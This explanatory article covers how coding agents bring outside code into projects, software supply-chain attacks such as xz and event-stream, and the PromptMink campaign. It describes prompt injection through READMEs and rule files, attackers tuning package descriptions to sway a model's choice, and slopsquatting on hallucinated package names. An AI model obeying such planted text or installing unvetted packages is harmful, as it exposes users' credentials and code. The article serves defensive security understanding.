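# Coding agents and third-party code: supply-chain risk, licences and the review of diffs

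## What happens when a coding agent brings outside code into a project?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project, runs commands and edits files to complete a programming task. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Agents build on other people's code, as programmers have long done. When a public project already does something the task requires, an agent can fetch that code and add it within minutes. The code can bring malicious instructions, security flaws, further packages and licence terms with it. How much a team can later find out about these depends a good deal on how the code was added, because each method changes different files and leaves a different trace.

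In a hypothetical example, a small team maintains a web application for booking meeting rooms. Its users want repeating bookings ("every second Tuesday until June"), and an open-source calendar project already has code that turns such a rule into a list of dates. A team member asks an agent to add the feature. The booking application is the host project, meaning the project that receives the outside code. The calendar project is upstream, meaning the repository or package the code comes from.

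### From the request to the diff

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's command-line agent works. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working directory, and sends it to a language model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

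In the booking task, the agent would probably use its first calls to read the host's own code and find where that code saves a booking. Next it searches, and it may download the whole calendar repository to look through it. Then it edits files, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. It finishes with a short message saying that repeating bookings now work. But as Bolin points out, the main output of such a session is often the code on the user's machine. The team usually sees that code as a diff, a line-by-line record of what a proposed change adds to and removes from the project's files. A diff that is waiting for someone to accept it into the project is a pull request.

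The diff shows changes to files, but not which repositories the agent opened, which alternatives it passed over or which commands it ran. The session can also lose detail, because a model can process only so much text at once, and Codex replaces a conversation that grows too long with a shorter version. For GitHub's own agent, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes how each commit (a saved change in Git, the system most projects use to track versions) names Copilot as its author and the person who set the task as co-author, and links to the full log. The link helps an auditor who already suspects something, but a reviewer who wants to know where forty lines of date arithmetic came from still has to search the log.

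### Four routes into the host project

The most familiar route is to install a package. The agent picks one from a registry, a public store of packages such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and installs it. This changes two files in the host project. The manifest, which lists the packages the project requests directly, gains a line. The lockfile, a generated file that records the exact version of every installed package, may gain many more, because the new package can need others. Any package the project needs to build or run is a dependency, and one that is installed because another dependency needs it is a transitive dependency. The agent also writes a little code to call the package. The package's source normally goes into a folder that Git ignores, so the diff contains the package's name and version but none of its code. Of the four routes, this one leaves the best record of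 where the code came from, since anyone can look up the name and version years later.

Vendoring means copying upstream source files into the host project instead of installing them as a package. The diff therefore contains every imported line, as new files in a folder such as "vendor". The record of origin is whatever the person or agent doing the copying writes down. Some upstream files carry a notice at the top with the project's name and licence, but the exact version is easily lost. *Semantic vendoring* (2026), an essay by the developer of a vendoring tool, says that usually the host project edits the copies, upstream keeps improving, and nobody merges the two again, because doing so by hand means working out afresh what each side has changed.

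An agent can also port the feature by reading the upstream code and writing a version that fits the host, perhaps in another programming language. The changes go wherever the feature belongs, in new and existing files, and follow the host's naming habits. The files need not mention the upstream project. In *Launder-Bench*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured how little trace of the source can remain. They had an agent (Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default) turn each of 282 real repositories into tests and descriptions of what its parts do. They then hid the source, and the agent rebuilt the project from the descriptions and repaired it until the tests passed.

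The researchers next tested whether software could connect the rewrites with their sources. The best detector that could handle the full set, a code-comparison model named UniXcoder, scored 0.66 at separating related pairs of repositories from independent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given 20 candidate sources, it ranked the true one first in 22% of cases. But two calendar programs written independently also resemble each other, so ranking first proves little. Hu and colleagues therefore counted a match only when the rewrite resembled its source more closely than any independent project in the same field did. UniXcoder met this test in 1% of cases. These results are closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the procedure deliberately removes clues, and an ordinary port, made with the upstream files open, will probably keep more of the original names and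 structure. Still, a team that wants to know where a port came from should record the source at the time, because similarity tools may not be able to identify it later.

The last route involves no fetching at all. Language models learn from large collections of public code, and a model can reproduce some of it when a task resembles what it trained on. The diff then looks like any other newly written code, and the session log contains no visit to a source. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, tested four openly available models for this. They gave each model the first line of a function from its training data, along with some of the code before it, and let the model write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as memorised in its logic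 if three things held:

- at least 80% of the outputs matched;
- the text of the two versions differed substantially;
- a closely related model without the same exposure to that data failed to produce an equivalent.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the data. The models reproduced a further 0.3% to 1.0% almost word for word. Comparing text alone missed more than 90% of the functions flagged by running the code. These percentages don't measure how often this happens in everyday agent work, because the sample held only functions with logic that an owner might want to protect, the prompts supplied the exact opening of each one, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters. Meeus and colleagues found that the larger of two models from the same family memorised 20% to 70% more.

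Some tools try to supply the missing record. GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) that when the agent generates code that matches a public repository, the session log highlights the match and links to the original. Organisations can have Copilot block such matches in other settings, but blocking does not work for the agent, which only highlights them. According to GitHub's instructions, each log entry in the code editor gives the address of the matching file and its licence, or NOASSERTION if GitHub found no licence. GitHub's documentation describes matches as infrequent, but given the findings on restructured logic, this offers only limited reassurance, because code can do what the original does without looking much like it. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that searches the web for snippets similar to generated code and then reads the licence at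 each likely origin. It needs no access to the training data, but it can only suggest possible origins.

Outside code often enters a project by more than one route at once. A ported feature may call a package that the upstream version also used, so the same pull request contains both code rewritten in the host project's style and new lockfile entries.

### Software transplantation, before and after agents

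Researchers were automating ports well before coding agents existed. They call this software transplantation, in which an "organ" (the code for one feature) is moved from a donor program to a host. *Reusing Battle-tested Code* (Songpetchmongkol, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 such techniques from 2008 to 2025 and organises the field around seven steps that Mark Harman and colleagues proposed in 2013. The right-hand column below applies each step to the booking task.

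| Step | What it requires | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Localise | Find the feature's code in the donor | Search the calendar repository for the code that expands a rule into dates |
| Abstract | Capture the feature's control flow and data flow | Read that code and the helper functions it calls |
| Target | Find a place for it in the host | Read the booking code to see where a booking is saved |
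| Interface | Build the connection through which the host uses the feature | Write a function that turns a booking form into a repeat rule |
| Insert | Put the code in place | Edit the files |
| Validate | Confirm that the host has the new function and still does everything it did before | Run the existing tests and write new ones |
| Repeat | Go round again until the transplant works | Read the failures and revise |

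µScalpel, a tool from 2015, gives an idea of how the earlier techniques divided the labour. An engineer marked the start of the feature in the donor with a special comment and marked the insertion point in the host. The tool traced which statements the feature depended on. It then used genetic programming, a method that generates many variants of a program and keeps the better ones, to find a small set of statements that compiled, ran without crashing and passed the feature's tests. In one case it moved a video encoder from the program x264 into the VLC media player in 26 hours, against an estimated 20 days of human work. The engineers had supplied more than two marks, however. They had also extended the host's tests and rewritten the donor's tests by hand to suit the host.

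Songpetchmongkol and colleagues found that 93% of the techniques they reviewed fully automated the adaptation of the code, but 88% still needed an engineer to locate it. In 67% of all techniques, the engineer only had to give a light hint, such as an entry point or a pasted snippet. Another 19% needed a search query, and one technique required the engineer to label every component of the donor code. Close to half also needed the engineer to choose the insertion point. The reviewers found no company that had adopted any of the techniques, and they suspect that this preparatory work is a main reason.

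Agents take over much of that preparation. They routinely search unfamiliar repositories from a one-sentence description and write tests. In *Launder-Bench*, an agent carried out several of the steps in sequence across whole repositories, including repeated repair against tests, although the rewritten code stood alone and did not have to fit into a host project. The survey is more reserved. It describes language models as aids to individual steps and predicts that the engineer's burden will move from finding the code to describing precisely what is wanted. On either view, a person still has to judge whether the upstream is a good one to take from and whether the tests would detect a faulty transplant. Engineers who had to find the entry point themselves also had to read some of the donor's code first, and that reading is lost when an agent finds the entry point unaided.

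The survey's main argument for transplantation is that code with years of production use is more reliable than code a model has just generated. This is a good argument for code copied unchanged, but each adaptation weakens it because the years of use belong to the upstream version. A port into another language has no such history. The survey also credits transplantation with avoiding the security risks of external libraries, which is only partly true. A copied function is safe from later malicious releases upstream, but it keeps any flaws it had when it was copied, and updating the upstream package will not fix them.

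### Keeping a copy in step with upstream

Suppose the agent vendors the calendar code and the team then edits it to make repeating bookings skip public holidays. Six months later, the upstream project fixes a leap-year bug. Installing the new version would erase the holiday rule, but keeping the old one would leave the bug in place. Regraft, a tool released in summer 2026 as an extension for the coding agent Pi, addresses this problem. *pi-regraft* (osolmaz, 2026) documents the procedure.

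1. The user names an upstream repository, a branch, optionally a folder within it, and an empty destination in the host project. Regraft fetches the code and copies it in. It writes the source and the exact upstream commit into a file named regraft.json, which pins the import: it fixes the code to one known version. It then saves the untouched copy as a commit of its own.
2. The agent or a programmer edits the copied files and commits the edits like any others. A short note in regraft.json can record why an edit exists ("skip public holidays").
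3. When upstream has moved on, Regraft reads the old untouched copy out of the host project's history and fetches the new upstream commit.
4. It combines three versions of the code: the old untouched copy, the team's edited copy and the new upstream copy. It commits the new upstream copy, again untouched, as the base for next time, and places the combined version in the working files.
5. Where the two sides clash, the agent receives the list of affected files and the notes, and proposes a resolution. The team runs its checks and commits the result.

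The fourth step is a three-way merge, which requires the untouched copy. With only the edited copy and the new upstream copy, a tool cannot distinguish a line that the team added from a line that upstream deleted, so the holiday rule would look like something to remove. With the untouched copy as a base, the tool can work out the team's changes and upstream's changes separately and apply both. Microsoft's *Stop cherry-picking, start merging, Part 5* (2018) explains that the commits leading up to the two versions have no effect on the result.

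Two kinds of conflict remain. In a textual conflict, both sides have changed the same lines, and Git marks them. A semantic conflict is harder to catch because the merge completes without an error but the resulting code is wrong. If upstream began to return dates in universal time while the team's edit still assumed local time, no lines would clash, but some bookings would fall on the wrong day. *Semantic vendoring* gives such problems to the language model, since resolving them requires working out what each change was for. Deterministic code still handles fetching, merging and record-keeping. The essay relies on the type checker, the tests and "review of the final diff" for correctness. It gives no figures on how often the model resolves conflicts correctly, so the case for the method is a design argument by the tool's own developer.

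The method also requires the team to keep the untouched copies in the project's history as separate commits, which lets a reviewer distinguish upstream's code from the team's edits. Many teams squash each pull request into a single commit when they accept it, but doing that here destroys the base for the next merge. If a base is missing, Regraft stops with an error rather than fetching the old version from upstream again. A companion agent, Regrafter, can run an update from start to finish, but it needs the user's permission to commit edits, push them or open a pull request, and it pauses for a decision when upstream's behaviour conflicts with the team's.

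StrongDM, a company that sells access-control software, automates more of the process. StrongDM's *Semport* defines a "semport" as an automated port that preserves what the code means, often from one programming language to another. It can happen once, after which the company owns the result, or continuously, with agents translating each upstream change into the internal version. StrongDM says it might not use the original because it is in the wrong language, brings dependencies the company cannot accept, or fits badly with internal systems. A line-by-line merge is of little help between two languages, so a model has to translate every change, whereas Regraft needs one only for conflicting changes. StrongDM says the work runs "while our human team members sleep". It calls the arrangement a form of dependency, which seems right, because it takes changes "from an upstream we trust" and relies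 much more on that existing trust than on inspecting each change.

The developers of Effect, a TypeScript library, recommend vendoring for a different purpose. They advise teams to copy the library's full source into the project so that an agent can read it. They argue that agents learn more from real code than from documentation, and that installed packages often contain only compiled code. The agent's instructions tell it to treat the copy as read-only and never import from it. The application still uses the normal package, and each update of the reference copy arrives as one squashed commit. If the agent follows these instructions, the copy never runs. However, the suggested command follows the library's main branch, so the copy may differ from the version in the team's lockfile. The developers also suggest having the agent write pattern files with examples "copied or adapted" from the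 source, which starts to turn reference material into imported code.

Whichever arrangement the booking team chooses, someone outside the team wrote the code, or wrote what the model learned from, and a team member has to decide whether to accept it. With a package, that person accepts a name, a version and a body of code that the diff does not contain. With vendored files, the reviewer can at least read the code. With a port, the reviewer sees the agent's version and may never see the original. With code from a model's training, the reviewer may accept outside work without learning that any was involved. Regraft is itself distributed as a package, and its distribution page includes a warning that Pi packages can execute code and influence the agent's behaviour, along with a request to review the source before installing.

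## How do software supply-chain attacks work, and what changes when an agent picks the code?

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through code or tools they get from someone else. If the booking team or its agent fetches and runs the malicious code, the attacker does not need to break into the team's computers. Attackers used this method long before coding agents existed, and the best-documented cases involve no agent. These cases differ mainly in what the attacker controls.

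| What the attacker controls | How the malicious code reaches a project | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading name | Someone installs the wrong package | Typosquatting, dependency confusion |
| A publishing account | The right package gets a malicious new version | Shai-Hulud, 2025 |
| A maintainer's trust | An apparent volunteer gains the right to publish | event-stream, 2018; xz, 2024 |
| The build system | Clean source code turns into a malicious program before it reaches the customer | SolarWinds, 2020 |

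Only a misleading name leaves a visible mistake in the host project's diff. With the other methods, the manifest and lockfile list the package the team meant to install with a new version number, as they would after a harmless update.

### From misleading names to build systems

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a package under a name very close to a popular one and waits for someone to mistype or misremember the popular name. Dependency confusion can work even when the name is typed correctly. Suppose the booking team keeps an internal package called "booking-dates" on a private registry. An attacker who learns the name can register it on the public registry with a higher version number, and an installation tool that checks both registries may take the public one. In slopsquatting, a variant that arose with language models, the attacker registers a name that models tend to invent.

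An attacker with a stolen publishing account can put malicious code into a package that people already use. In September 2025 someone automated this with Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that moved through npm. It compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The malware searched each infected machine for credentials, including GitHub access tokens and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and sent them to the attacker. According to *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), from New Zealand's cyber security centre, NCSC NZ, it then logged in to npm with the developer's stolen credentials and put malicious code into other packages. Anyone who installed one of those could spread the infection further.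 The compromised packages included some published by the security company CrowdStrike, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

An attacker can sometimes get access by asking for it. The JavaScript package event-stream had more than 1.5 million downloads a week in 2018, and over 1,600 other packages depended on it, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. Its author, who goes by dominictarr, had written it for fun years earlier and no longer used it. When a stranger offered to take over the work, he agreed. He explained in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that sharing publishing rights had long been common practice, and that "it looked like someone who was actually trying to help me".

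On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer released a version of event-stream that added a dependency called flatmap-stream. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that this package carried encrypted code in a file disguised as test data, and used the description of the project it was running in as the decryption key. Only the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, worked. The code altered Copay during its release build so that the finished wallet would steal the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin. In every other project it did nothing, so no ordinary test would have revealed it. Copay shipped the code in several releases.

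npm learned of the attack eleven weeks after the new dependency arrived, because a programmer had looked into an odd warning message from a different tool. The CNCF entry gives a rough estimate of 12 million downloads of the affected version, though few of them can have done any harm. A reviewer of event-stream's own changes could have asked why it suddenly needed an unknown package. For a team that used event-stream indirectly, the same event would have been an extra entry in a lockfile.

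An attacker who controls the build system can add malicious code to a program without changing its source code. SolarWinds, a US company, sold a network-management program called Orion to businesses and government departments. Russian hackers inserted code during the company's build process, and SolarWinds sent the result to customers as a normal update. In January 2021 four US security and intelligence agencies stated that about 18,000 organisations had been affected, and that they had confirmed a compromise at fewer than ten federal agencies. The attackers went on to exploit far fewer organisations than had received the malicious update. SolarWinds's programmers could have reviewed every change to their source repository without finding the malicious code, because the hackers added it during the build.

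### The xz backdoor

The attack on xz exploited a maintainer's trust and the differences between the source code and the release. XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and many Linux systems include its library, liblzma. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events from mailing lists and public commits.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to XZ Utils, which Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Several more patches followed over the next few months. In April 2022, when Collin had already accepted four of them, a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain on the mailing list that patches took years. In June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. About two weeks later,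 a "Dennis Ens" expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Kumar and Ens were probably invented. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in data breaches.

The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code directly to the repository. As The Intercept (2024) noted, a co-maintainer did not need anyone's approval to do so. Jia Tan published his first release in March 2023, and for another year most of his work was genuine. Collin later reread the commits one by one. In his review notes for Tukaani, the umbrella project for xz, he marks most of them as fine, sometimes after correcting an ordinary bug. He dates the first commit that prepared the backdoor to January 2024. Until then, Jia Tan's record gave people good reason to trust him.

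The backdoor came in two parts. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added some binary test files to the repository. This was normal for a compression library, which has to be tested on damaged and unusual archives. The project's README had for years included a note that many of these files were handmade and had no other source code. Two of the new files contained most of the backdoor, disguised, but nothing in the repository would activate it.

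The other part appeared the next day in the release archive for version 5.6.0, the compressed file that Linux distributions download and build from. It was an altered copy of a build file named build-to-host.m4. When a distribution built its package from the archive, this file extracted the hidden code from the test data and inserted it into liblzma. It did so only if certain conditions were met, one of which was that the build was producing a Debian or RPM package. Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suggested that this condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

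The absence of build-to-host.m4 from the repository aroused no suspicion because such files were normally left out. XZ Utils used Autotools, an old and widely used set of tools for preparing a program to build on different systems. When a maintainer makes a release with Autotools, it usually adds helper files to the archive so that users can build the program without installing Autotools. Collin's notes confirm that it was correct to keep build-to-host.m4 out of the repository. Even Allbery (2024), who knew these tools well, had to correct his own belief that the repository had contained the legitimate version of the file, in *GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor*. A project can avoid this difference between repository and archive if it is willing to keep the generated build scripts in the repository and release a plain snapshot, as Eigler (2024) pointed out on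 another mailing list. Checking signatures would not have exposed the attack, because Jia Tan had created and signed the malicious archives himself, as Collin, whose handle is Larhzu, stated in *xz backdoor* (2024).

The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH itself doesn't use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages background services on Linux, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. The backdoor let an attacker send hidden commands at the start of a connection and run anything on the machine without logging in.

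Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor while looking into something else. He noticed that logins on a development version of Debian were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems in liblzma. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and without that delay he might have had no reason to look. He first suspected a fault in Debian's own package, then traced the delay to the backdoor. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first malicious release, when the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems.

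Someone who read every diff in the public repository would have seen the test files arrive and, in March, seen Jia Tan replace two of them, explaining that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. But an ordinary diff does not show the contents of binary files, and the raw bytes would have meant little to a reader anyway. Freund remarked that version 5.6.0 did not use the files in its tests, which would have been a useful clue. Collin's notes cast some doubt on this, because the test script automatically picked up any file in the folder.

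One piece of sabotage was visible in a late February commit, which put a stray full stop at the start of a line in a build file. As a result, the build always treated Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do, as missing. Collin is listed as the committer, and he probably overlooked the full stop, which would be easy to miss.

Reviewing diffs could not have revealed the altered build-to-host.m4, because nobody committed it. To find it, someone would have had to compare the archive with the repository and account for each extra file. After the attack, one participant in a Debian discussion argued that it would be a win if future attackers had to put their backdoors into Git for everybody to see. Adrian (2024) replied by attaching the malicious file and asking whether readers could find the bad part unaided, or would have looked for it at all. He added that Debian had regenerated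 the project's build scripts when it built the package. The backdoor survived because the altered file was one of the sources for those scripts. Adrian's challenge is fair, but a public commit would at least have given other people the chance to examine the file and left a dated record of who added it.

### Attacks in 2026

The known cases from the first half of 2026 mostly involve maintainers' accounts. At the end of March an attacker published a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests that is downloaded millions of times a day. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland reports that the attacker posed as a real company, built trust in a fake Slack workspace and persuaded the maintainer, Jason Saayman, to install malware that gave access to his computer. The newsletter adds that trusted publishing, a registry feature that checks who published a version, can't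 verify that the person meant to publish it.

In May someone compromised node-ipc, another widely used npm package. Lupin & Holmes' *node-ipc Compromised* (2026) identifies a likely way in. One co-maintainer had been silent for years but could still publish, and the account's contact address used the expired domain of a defunct company. Anyone who registered that domain could have received mail for the address, including a password reset. Lupin & Holmes infer this from public records and stress that they did not observe the reset. On 1 June, according to the blogger Vivian Voss, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account republished 32 packages from Red Hat's cloud services. Each one searched for credentials, including the tokens needed to publish more packages.

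These cases show that the methods still work, but they don't give a yearly rate, and a count of packages doesn't show how many people installed them. Companies that sell package scanners publish much larger totals. They benefit commercially if the problem looks large, and they decide for themselves what to count as malicious, so their totals are best treated as claims by interested parties. The same caution applies to Amazon, which sells cloud and security services and in August attributed a surge in open-source supply-chain attacks to a North Korean hacker group (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

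Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, write that several recent attacks focus on agentic AI in particular, citing those on Axios and, in May, on the client software of the AI company Mistral. That description fits Mistral's client better than Axios, which all kinds of web software use. They also mention a March attack on LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models. The attack tried to steal the keys that programs use to reach AI services. An agent needs such a key to work, which gives attackers another credential to steal.

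### What an agent changes

If a coding agent had installed the malicious version of Axios, the user would have received the same malware as a programmer who installed it by hand. The agent and the programmer would both have trusted the package because of its name and history, without reading its code. The malware would also have had much the same access. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an agent running on a personal laptop has the same permissions as its user, so it can reach stored passwords and keys. Gumbley and Ryan note in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers' machines were already attractive targets because developers need wide privileges to do their work. A package can also be safe for years and turn malicious in a minor release, whether a person or an agent installs the update.

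Using an agent does change how packages are selected. An attacker who wants a particular programmer to pick a malicious package has to guess what will persuade that person, and a failed attempt may make them suspicious. An agent's choice comes largely from a language model, and the attacker can often use the same model. They can give it tasks like the victim's, see which package it recommends, and adjust their own package's description until the model recommends it. The victim never sees these tests. The tests are imperfect because a model's answers vary from run to run, the victim's project adds context that the attacker lacks, and AI companies replace their models often. But an attacker targeting thousands of users needs to succeed with only some of them. In its August warning, Amazon observed that attackers "are beginning to probe AI-based code systems", which suggests that this kind of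 testing has started but doesn't show how well it works.

A coding agent may also follow documentation as instructions. When a README says "install this helper first", a programmer can treat it as advice from a stranger, but an agent receives it alongside the user's request, as part of the text that determines its next action. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for deliberate attempts to exploit this. Gumbley and Ryan warn that a compromised dependency or a file of project rules can give an agent commands that it then carries out. Older attacks needed malicious code to run, but with an agent an ordinary English sentence can be enough to start an attack, provided the agent has permission to carry out the instruction.

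The more freedom an agent has, the later a person sees the new code. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) define six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5, by what the human must still approve. At L2, the agent proposes edits, and the person approves each set as a diff before it takes effect. At L3, the agent runs commands and installs packages while the person supervises, so a flaw can already affect the developer's machine. At L4, the person reviews only the finished result, such as a pull request. The same product can work at any of these levels, depending on how someone uses it.

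A package can include an install script, a command that runs on the user's machine during installation. Malware like Shai-Hulud could use one to find credentials and send them away hours before an L4 agent opens a pull request. The reviewer might then spot the strange dependency and keep it out of the project by rejecting the change, but the attacker would still have the credentials.

Programmers have always run installation commands without reading the code first, but a programmer who types the command has at least seen the package's name and decided to install it. An agent does not make an install script any more dangerous, but it may add several packages in the middle of a long task, and Vyskočil and colleagues list its ability to do so without asking as a benefit. They agree that requiring approval for every command is effective as long as the user pays attention, but they expect most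 developers to click "allow all" sooner or later. Gumbley and Ryan raise a similar concern about approval fatigue, though both are predictions from experience rather than measurements.

Agents also concentrate choices. Thousands of programmers who need a calendar package will search in different places, ask different colleagues and choose different packages. If they all use agents based on the same model, many may get the same recommendation. An attacker who finds a weakness in how that model picks packages can therefore reach many unconnected projects at once, including projects too small to target individually. Attackers could already reach many projects through a popular package, as event-stream showed, but the event-stream attacker first had to gain control of a package that people used. A model might recommend a package that had no users the week before. The concentration can also help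 defenders, since a company that runs a coding agent could block a malicious package for all its users at once, though only after someone has identified it.

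## How does an agent come to add a malicious or invented package?

A coding agent can choose a real package that an attacker has made attractive, or use a package name that a language model invented and an attacker may since have registered. Instruction files written by strangers can cause either mistake. The installation command looks ordinary in every case, so the useful evidence is how the agent got the name.

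### PromptMink

On 28 February 2026, a commit added a package named @solana-launchpad/sdk to openpaw-graveyard, an agent that trades cryptocurrency on its own. The agent was apparently built for a programming contest about the Solana blockchain. The commit lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, traced where the new dependency led.

The package offered functions for cryptocurrency work, and its own code was harmless. But installing it also automatically installed a dependency, @validate-sdk/v2, which posed as a tool for checking data and stole secrets. The payload's early versions searched the folder they ran in, and every folder below it, for .env and .json files, where programmers often keep passwords and keys. Later versions searched much more of the machine, copied whole projects and left a key that would let the attackers log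 in again. A trading program's keys can control money, although Pezo doesn't report that anyone lost any.

Pezo works for ReversingLabs, a company that sells software scanning. He named the campaign PromptMink and sorted its packages into bait and payload. To be trusted, a bait package needs working functions, good documentation and a history of ordinary releases. A payload needs no reputation because it is installed as a dependency of the bait, without anyone choosing it. The bait packages also listed many real, very popular dependencies, such as Axios, so the malicious one stood out less.

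Within weeks, this separation let the attackers replace a payload that npm had removed. Their first payload, @hash-validator/v2, appeared on npm in September 2025, and the bait did not include it until version 1.0.2. ReversingLabs began to detect the payload on 25 September, and npm removed it on 7 October. That same day, the attackers published the identical code as @validate-sdk/v2, continuing the old version numbering, and released a new version of the bait that depended on it. On 20 November, JFrog, another security company, published a report on part of the campaign. Within the day, the attackers released a new version of a second bait package that pointed to @validate-sdk/v2.

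Because the attackers used two packages, each removal took away only the payload, which was easy to replace. If they had put everything in one package, they would also have lost its name, its release history and any users it had gained. A project that accepted updates to the bait could receive the new payload without anyone making a new decision. npm could have stopped this by removing the bait too, but someone who scanned only the bait's own files would have found nothing wrong with it.

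Over seven months, ReversingLabs counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages. These figures don't measure how many people installed the packages. Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, based on its targets, servers and persistence.

@validate-sdk/v2 had been on npm for almost five months when the commit to openpaw-graveyard was made, so a rule to wait some days before using a new package would not have blocked it. A check against ReversingLabs' database probably would have, since the company says it had been detecting malicious versions since October.

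### Did the attackers write their documentation for agents?

Pezo argues that the attackers wrote their packages' documentation to persuade coding agents. An agent looking for a package compares descriptions with its task, so a README that seems to fit perfectly has a good chance of being chosen. The READMEs in this campaign contained long, boastful descriptions of how well the packages worked, and the many packages each had a narrow purpose. The two users he identified, openpaw-graveyard and a bot called Zora, both involved AI systems. Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency token.

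The attackers used language models themselves. One README still contained a model's question about whether it should "also obfuscate the README a bit". They could easily have tested their descriptions on a model too, but Pezo found no record of such tests, and a simpler explanation fits the same READMEs. Models tend to write long, confident documentation for any reader, so attackers who had a model write READMEs to fool programmers would probably have produced something very similar. ReversingLabs had previously linked the same group to a campaign that lured human developers with fake job interviews.

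Two known users are also weak evidence of who installed the packages, because both were found through public traces that agents leave, a forum post in one case and a co-author line in the other. A programmer who installed a package by hand in a private project would have left neither. Pezo writes that the packages fooled agents more successfully than humans, but gives no figures for either group. In the body of the article he writes that agents "might have been" the real targets, but in the questions and answers at the end he treats this as settled.

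It is similarly unclear why the attackers moved the later payloads from JavaScript into compiled programs. Pezo suggests that this hid the code from language models, which read text files more easily. But he also explains that scanners kept catching the earlier versions, which would have been reason enough to change.

The co-author line on the one commit that names Claude shows that Claude took part, but not who picked the package. The agent may have found it in a search, or the developer may have asked for it by name, in which case the lure fooled the developer and the agent only carried out the choice. Nobody has published the prompt or the agent's reasoning, and it isn't known whether anyone read the diff before accepting it.

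ReversingLabs has a commercial interest in the more alarming reading, because its article recommends the company's own service for feeding scan results to coding agents. The article also shows Gemini advising against the bait once it has those results. Other researchers can check the package names, dates and file fingerprints, so there is little reason to doubt them. There is more reason to be cautious about the attackers' intentions, for which the evidence is thin.

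### Package hallucination and slopsquatting

PromptMink's packages existed before any agent chose them, but agents can also name packages that don't exist, which researchers call package hallucination. A language model writes text that is likely given what it has learned, and package names follow familiar patterns. When asked to add repeating bookings, it may combine words such as "calendar" and "recurrence" into a plausible name that no package has.

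If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails with an error. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers such names in advance. The attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names in its answers and checks which are unregistered. The attacker then publishes malicious packages under some of these names and waits for other users' models to produce them. Unlike typosquatting, which relies on a person's slip, this can work even if the user copies the command exactly.

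The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people do install such packages. In 2023 he noticed that models recommended a package called "huggingface-cli". That is the name of a real command, but the package that provides it had a different name. He uploaded an empty package as "huggingface-cli", and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. An Alibaba research project included the wrong name in its installation instructions.

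*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large measurement of how often language models invent packages. The researchers took the most upvoted questions on 240 programming topics from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and added a second set of tasks written by a language model. They had sixteen models answer in Python and JavaScript, which produced 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

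An attacker gains little by registering an invented package name that a model produces only once. According to the security company Socket, the researchers therefore took 500 prompts that had led to invented names and ran each one ten more times. Some names recurred more than others. The recurring names are the useful ones to register, and an attacker can find them by the same method.

These results are outdated, because the models date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026: two versions of Claude and one model each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Across 199,840 answers, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names did not exist, depending on the model, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one such name. The best of the newer models did about as well as the best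 one from 2024. The earlier wide gap between commercial and open models did not appear, though DeepSeek's was the only open model tested.

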